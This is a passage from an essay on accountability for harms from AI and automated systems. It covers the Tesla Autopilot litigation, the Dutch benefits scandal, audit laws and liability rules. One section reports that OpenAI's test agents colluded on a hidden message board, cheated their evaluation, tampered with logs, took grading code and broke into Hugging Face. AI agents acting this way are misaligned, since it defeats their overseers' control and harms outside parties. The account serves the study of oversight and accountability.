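Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Vasquez was at fault because she could have put her phone away, which gave her more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. But the NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to her distraction, and no criminal court considered the company's part in Herzberg's death.

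### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone booking a flight when he dropped it and bent down to pick it up. He had also pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

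McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that Tesla could have prevented it too. They named three missing technologies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla:

- A location limit that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
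- A camera that checked whether he was paying attention.
- Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

#### What Tesla could foresee

Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, which shows it had foreseen that people might use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that a written warning was not enough when the car still let drivers turn on Autopilot on other roads.

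Tesla had also foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention. The car checked for hands on the wheel by measuring the force on it, which some owners faked by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. If a driver ignored its warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. But the driver could get Autopilot back by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

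The danger was already public knowledge. The NTSB had investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, and found that inattention and overreliance on automation had helped cause it. In 2017 it recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

Tesla's marketing may have made the problem worse. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that Autopilot was safer than a human driver. The plaintiffs used such statements as evidence, though the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the court criticised them for taking statements out of context.

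#### The verdict and the arithmetic

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot defective, either because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads or because it did too little to keep them attentive. In August the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. According to Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for Benavides's parents, which leaves about $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of the fault determines how much of these compensatory damages it owes, but does not affect the punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct.

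| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Benavides | $59 million | $19.5 million (33%) |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million (33%) |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million |

News reports round the total to $243 million. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) puts its compensatory share slightly lower, at $42.3 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, so outsiders cannot compare what he and Tesla paid. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury later awarded.

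Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. A case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

#### The arguments on appeal

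Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash and that the car was not defective. The Chamber adds that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented such reckless driving. Florida law requires courts to judge a product by the knowledge available when the company made it, and the Chamber says the three missing technologies were not yet standard. It also warns that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars brake unnecessarily and cause other crashes.

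These points seem stronger against the braking system than against the plaintiffs' simplest proposal, a longer lockout from Autopilot after a strikeout. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that this would have prevented the crash. Tesla's car could already lock a driver out, so the company would only have had to extend the lockout. Tesla called the expert's opinion too speculative, and McGee might indeed have dropped his phone and looked down even without Autopilot.

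The dispute over punitive damages depends only partly on how fault was divided. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be responsible for a third of a harm and still have behaved very badly. The Chamber argues that Florida law forbids punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met all the industry's standards, an argument that does not depend on Tesla's share of the fault.

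Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also filed a brief supporting Tesla. If the court does not overturn the verdict, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applies that multiple to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million and the jury's award would stand. If it uses only Tesla's $42.6 million share, the limit would be about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no higher than its compensatory share, which would bring its total to about $85 million.

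Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, also reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without that data, the jury would have had less evidence of what Tesla's system did before the crash.

McGee and Vasquez were both looking away from the road while relying on automation. In McGee's case, a civil jury could weigh his conduct against Tesla's. No court weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's, because her criminal case concerned only her own guilt and Uber settled early with the family, so no jury heard their claim.

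### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose which applications to check. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), the model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score, and officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise the score.

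The reviewing officials received no explanation of the score. They could not tell whether the model had selected a family because of a suspicious claim or because of the parents' nationality, so they could not judge whether there was good reason to suspect the family.

Many families suffered the greatest harm after the review. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it after failing to account for a few hundred euros. Officials also classified many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. Some families fell deep into debt and lost their homes.

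The model selected only some of these families. Anti-fraud teams also targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. A fairer model would have spared some families an investigation, but the same rule would still have made small mistakes very expensive.

#### Warnings and inquiries

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Later that year, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and also recommended compensation. Both warnings were about the stopped benefits, not the model, so they do not show that anyone foresaw discrimination by the model.

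The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers and officials, parliament for passing a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding a strict interpretation of it for years. The country's highest administrative court abandoned that interpretation only in October 2019.

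This is a national example of the problem of many hands. Parliament wanted strict action against fraud, officials applied the law strictly, and judges deferred to what they took the law to require. Each institution could blame another, and the inquiry held all of them responsible rather than singling out one official.

The consequences for individuals were limited. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but an election was due two months later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which in effect moved public money between parts of the state.

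The government promised each parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses, and cancelled many of their debts. Tens of thousands of parents qualified. Taxpayers bear this cost, although most had no part in the decisions. Many families waited years for compensation, and money could not undo everything that had happened to them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

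In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, but they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first account, the agents acted on their own and were trying to steal the solutions to the test.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the incident. Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report.

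Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's full report, about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

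METR's explanation of the attack differs from OpenAI's first account. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Better protection of the answers would help prevent theft, but agents trying to get a high score may look for any weakness in the scoring.

In another incident, on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

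#### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and ran the environments that failed to contain them, so it was the developer, deployer and operator. One company therefore held the knowledge and control that were divided among a vendor, a bank and an officer in the loan example.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

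OpenAI presumably thought its agents might cause damage outside the test environment, since it was testing their ability to break into computers and had isolated them. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board and attack this particular company, but cheating on tests was a known problem. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat.

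These facts support California's claim but do not settle it. A court would also need to know what OpenAI's staff had learned before 7 July, which safeguards they had considered, and what a reasonable developer would have done with the same information. The incident of 19 July would be easier to foresee if OpenAI had already understood what happened the week before.

The public evidence is more limited than it was for the Uber crash. The NTSB, a federal agency with a legal mandate to investigate, took twenty months. METR and Greenblatt had six days, and OpenAI decided which period they could investigate and could redact information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out. METR has since called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

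### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, someone had foreseen at least part of the danger. Uber had trained its operators for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, Tesla had built a lockout for inattentive drivers, a Dutch legal adviser had recommended compensation, and OpenAI had isolated its agents. But the precautions were too weak, or the people with authority did not act on the warning. These cases are closer to what Lee and colleagues heard from IBM's developers than to Matthias's account of machines that surprise everyone.

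But four famous cases cannot show how often this happens. Disaster investigators search for earlier warnings, and in a large organisation they will often find one. To know whether Miller's email was unusual, one would have to read the emails at companies whose test cars never killed anyone. Unforeseeable harms may also be less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because negligence is harder to prove.

The cases are equally poor evidence of how often an operator takes the blame alone. Vasquez's conviction is well known partly because hers was the first fatal crash of its kind. The Tesla verdict is unusual too. According to Marquette University Law School, the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash found that Tesla was not to blame; the driver in that crash had been drinking. Companies have settled many other cases before a jury could divide the fault. An estimate would require a much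 larger set of accidents, chosen without regard to who was blamed and including accidents that never reached a court or a newspaper.

| Case | Who could have prevented the harm | What people had foreseen | Who got the blame | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Vasquez; Uber's engineers and managers | Pedestrians away from crosswalks; operators on their phones | Vasquez in criminal court; the NTSB also criticised Uber and Arizona | Uber, in a settlement; Vasquez, in restitution |
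| Benavides v. Tesla | McGee; Tesla | Inattentive drivers; use on unsuitable roads | McGee (67%) and Tesla (33%) | McGee, in a settlement; Tesla owes $242.6 million unless its appeal succeeds |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ministers, officials, parliament and courts | Wrongful treatment of parents, by 2017 | All of these institutions; the cabinet resigned | The families at first, then taxpayers |
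| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Agents that cheat on tests or escape isolation | OpenAI, in California's lawsuit | Not yet decided |

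## Duties imposed before harm occurs, and whether they work

Uber, Tesla, the Dutch tax authority and OpenAI largely decided for themselves how much to do about dangers they could see. Some laws take away part of that decision by requiring an organisation to let a person overrule its AI system, to write down whom the system could harm, to pay an outsider to test it, or to publish a plan for preventing disasters. Most of these laws are too recent for their effect on harm to have been measured. Evaluations so far mostly cover whether organisations comply and how well they do the required work.

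### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes credit scoring and most software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

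- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it recommends
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This resembles Mohsen and Naumov's peer oversight, because either person can prevent a wrongful identification. But EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

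High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Nobody can yet study how companies apply Article 14, so the evidence comes from experiments and older policies.

The Act places these duties on companies rather than on the loan officer, which is better than a rule telling her to be careful. Article 26 also requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court might read "support" to include enough time. But the bank could give her a training course and an override button, leave her six minutes for each file, and claim that it had complied. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since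 the warning about errors in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not improve choices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate. A vendor can sell a poor model, and a government agency can defend buying it, by saying that a person makes the final decision, and neither has to fix the model. Workload adds to the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green's remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

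The experiments show that people oversee algorithms badly under the conditions researchers have tested, but another arrangement might still work. Green's proposal allows for that possibility. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

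### Testing the overseer first

Airports already test their overseers. Security software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

The bank could do something similar by planting 50 wrongful refusals among 1,000 files. Suppose the officer overrules 30 of the 50, or 60%, and 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, or 10%. The bank needs both figures, because an officer who overruled everything would catch all 50 errors. It could then repeat the test with fifteen minutes per file instead of six. If she caught 45 errors, the bank would know that its current schedule leaves 15 more of the 50 wrongful refusals uncorrected.

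Such a test needs cases with a known answer, which are rare in lending. The bank could plant files with data errors, such as a zero in an empty field, but it can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of. A good result would show that the officer can catch familiar mistakes under test conditions.

### Impact assessments in Canada and the EU

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they adopt it, and an impact assessment can be part of that. Canada's federal government has required one since 2020 for new systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), the assessment works roughly as follows:

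1. Officials answer dozens of questions about the project, the decision, the people it affects and the data. Riskier answers score more points.
2. They answer more questions about safeguards, such as whom they consulted and how they will check the data.
3. The tool turns the risk points into a percentage. If the safeguards score at least 80% of the possible points, it cuts the risk score by 15%.
4. The result places the system in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%.
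5. The department publishes the assessment and carries out the duties for that level.

At level III a person must make the final decision, while at level II the system can decide without direct human involvement. A benefits system with a risk score of 56% starts at level III, but good answers about safeguards lower it to level II, so the department no longer needs a person to decide. The lower level makes sense if the safeguards work, but the tool scores what officials write about them rather than how well they perform. The directive requires peer review by outside experts from level II upwards, which provides a partial check.

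Outsiders cannot work out a compliance rate without knowing which systems the directive covers. By the end of 2025, the government's new AI register listed more than 400 systems, but departments had published only a few dozen assessments. Most of the missing assessments may not have been required, because many of the listed systems make no decisions about people and the directive does not cover older ones.

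Article 27 of the AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The bank in the loan example would have to write one before it first used the model. The assessment would describe how and how often the bank planned to use the model, which groups the model might affect, how it might harm them, who would oversee it, and what the bank would do if the harm occurred, including how people could complain. The bank would send the results to a regulator but would not have to publish them.

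The question about affected groups might have prompted someone at the bank to consider applicants without a credit history. But the bank would still have to rely on the vendor or its own tests to learn how the model treats a zero.

There are no completed Article 27 assessments to study yet, because the duty begins in December 2027. The nearest evidence on quality is mixed. Many of the impact statements for NeurIPS were hasty and vague, while the structured questions in Deng and colleagues' interviews worked better. But even a good list of harms makes a system safer only if someone can delay the launch because of it. Canada's directive gives officials that power for the riskiest systems. A department's most senior official must approve level III systems, and a committee of ministers must approve level IV systems.

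### New York City's audits of hiring tools

An audit can reveal problems that a deployer would prefer not to look for, provided that the auditor sees the right data and somebody reads the result. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, summarises the two main duties: an employer must have had a tool audited within the year before using it, and must tell candidates about it. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website.

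The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.5
- Selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.4
- Impact ratio for women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

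Missing data can hide a low impact ratio. Suppose 20 more people applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 / 120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that such gaps were common enough that many of the audited tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule.

#### Why so few employers posted audits

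For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to manage applications.

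These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only one of them may need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues' questions replied that it did not. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that broke the law from one the law never covered.

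The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers fall outside the audit law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. A company could therefore avoid an audit by having a manager approve each recommendation and claiming that the manager's view counts for more than the score. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that human review is a poor substitute for an audit, because it did not keep the AI's bias out of the final choices.

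Other employers may have paid for an audit and kept it private. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some of their clients had done this, and that many tools, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

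Hiding a bad audit result can be rational for an employer, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that relies on the published audit could cost much more. The law also puts its duties on employers, even though software vendors usually hold the data and control the model. A similar law for lending would not bind the vendor in the loan example either.

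#### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, in which the department had found only one.

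Enforcement depends on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Applicants probably did not know that a tool had scored them, could not find the audit, or could not get a complaint through, though they may have been satisfied. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The law has produced some public data, and one employer told researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits and a standard format. They also recommend a duty to preserve old versions, because some employers and auditors replaced each audit with the next at the same web address. This would make audits easier to find and compare, but employers could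 still decide that they do not need an audit.

### Safety frameworks for the largest developers

Three states have imposed duties on the companies that build the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force | Main duties before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers |
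| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and forbids misleading statements about it, so the state can now enforce promises that were voluntary. But each company writes its own plan, so a company that promises strong precautions takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

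California's law is also about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A few hundred wrongful loan refusals would fall far below that threshold, even if a frontier model made them.

These laws leave less room for null compliance than Local Law 144 because an outsider can check a company's revenue more easily than the weight a manager gives a score. New York State's law, for instance, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

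Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of these developers. Whether the audits work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories then polluted less. A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is safe, but the study is rare experimental evidence that the design of an audit can reduce harm.

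### What a reviewer could confirm at Anthropic

Anthropic already lets outsiders review its safety work. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which affected its rating for chemical and biological risks.

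METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, so this conclusion may not hold as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

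The reviewers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and could correct an impression the public version gave. They could not find a problem that Anthropic had missed or had also left out of the internal version. A reader of the same document a year earlier might well have overlooked the classifier gap, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

Giving independent evaluators deeper access solves part of this problem. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. METR used wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but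 thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Although the reviewers now saw more evidence, readers could check less of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement for much of the rest.

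SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges doubts that an accountant with similar ties could legally audit a client.

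The objection about authority seems stronger. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but it cannot impose consequences. It can embarrass Anthropic, which may have some effect. METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then wrote an updated review in anticipation of changes to the text. This is evidence that outside review can improve a document, but showing that it makes models safer would require finding a decision that Anthropic changed because of a review.

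### A named owner for each AI agent

A large company may run thousands of AI agents, and an agent can easily end up with nobody in charge of it. Some companies therefore name a human owner for each one. Microsoft's identity system for agents distinguishes a technical owner, who can change an agent's settings, from a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether it should keep running.

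Giving every agent an owner is meant to prevent diffusion of responsibility. A developer who noticed a problem would at least know whom to tell, and a regulator or victim would know whom to ask.

Since 2016, British regulators have similarly required banks to name a senior manager for each important area, and they can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a large majority of firms reported that the scheme had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the scheme.

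The main objection is that a named owner can be blamed without having been given any power. An employee who is the named owner of 200 agents and has an hour a day for them can spend 18 seconds on each. If one of them deletes a customer's records, the employee would serve as a moral crumple zone that the company had set up in advance, taking the blame instead of the managers who decided on 200 agents per person.

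British regulators partly avoid this by naming senior managers, who control budgets and staff, and by asking whether they took reasonable steps. An owner of AI agents would need comparable powers. At the least, the owner should be able to see what the agent has done, have time to review it, and pause the agent without asking anyone. If someone at the company denies the owner these powers, that person should answer for the result. This is close to Jiang and Naumov's idea of responsibility for a gap.

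Even a powerful owner may miss harm that arises from interactions between agents. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had each had a different owner, each owner would have seen one agent posting on a message board, and possibly nobody would have seen a coordinated attack. So someone also has to own the environment where the agents interact.

### Cost and innovation

Companies object that all these duties cost money and delay useful products. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or about 5% to 9% of its value in total. Some developers would also need a new quality-management system, which a study for the Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up with one product can't spread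 that cost over many products as a large company can.

There is also evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the EU's data-protection law led about a third of apps to leave the market and halved the number of new ones. They estimated that users were worse off overall, but they did not count what users gained in privacy, and some of the lost apps may have been careless with personal data.

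One reply is to exempt small companies, as the state laws on frontier developers do. This works for catastrophic risks, which currently come mainly from the largest developers, but less well for ordinary discrimination, because a small vendor can sell one faulty model to many banks.

Another reply is that harm also costs money, and someone else usually pays. The bank pays for an impact assessment but the applicants get most of the benefit, so the bank has reason to do too little unless the law requires more. The Dutch government promised each recognised victim of the benefits scandal at least €30,000, which is more than the Commission's estimate for making a whole system comply and verifying it. But an assessment might not have prevented that scandal, since the tax authority ignored its own legal adviser.

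The objection is strongest against duties that produce documents nobody checks. If an employer in New York pays for an audit and then hides it, job seekers are no better off. Publishing the audit would cost the employer little more, but the audit could then be used in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered employers legal protection for audits done under a local law. Such protection would encourage employers to publish, but it could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence.

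## Who pays and who must report after harm

An AI system can still hurt someone after the company responsible for it has audited it, published a safety framework and trained the people who oversee it. Liability law then determines whether the victim gets any money, and from whom. It can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one.

### What a victim has to prove

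Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop, runs into a small child and injures him. The liability rule that applies determines what the child's family would have to prove against the manufacturer.

| Rule | What the family must prove | Where foreseeability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The manufacturer owed the child a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the injury | Whether a reasonable manufacturer would have expected this kind of injury and guarded against it |
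| Product liability | The dog was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Whether the manufacturer could expect people to use the dog this way and, in some legal systems, whether anyone could have discovered the defect |
| Strict liability | The dog caused the injury | Hardly at all, though the injury must come from the danger that justifies the rule |

Negligence is usually the hardest claim to prove. The family has to show what a reasonable company would have done, but most of the evidence is in the manufacturer's files. A manufacturer that took proper care owes nothing in negligence, however badly the child is hurt.

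Under EU product liability law, an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists only three things they must prove: the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In many US states, a claim about a product's design is closer to negligence, because the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

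Strict liability requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Common-law courts apply it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives, so the owner of a tiger pays for a mauling even if the cage was well built. Courts have not generally extended it to AI. If they did, the family could be paid even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for the galloping.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

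The EU's first product liability law, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software, including AI, as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

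The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Courts will probably take years to issue enough judgments to show how well it works.

Several provisions address arguments companies have made about AI. According to the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This is close to the philosophers' reply to Matthias that learning machines are predictably unpredictable. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make because they lose concentration. A contract cannot limit what a company owes an injured person.

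The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
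4. If the case is still too technical to prove, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption, but to win, an injured person no longer has to explain how a neural network works internally.

#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

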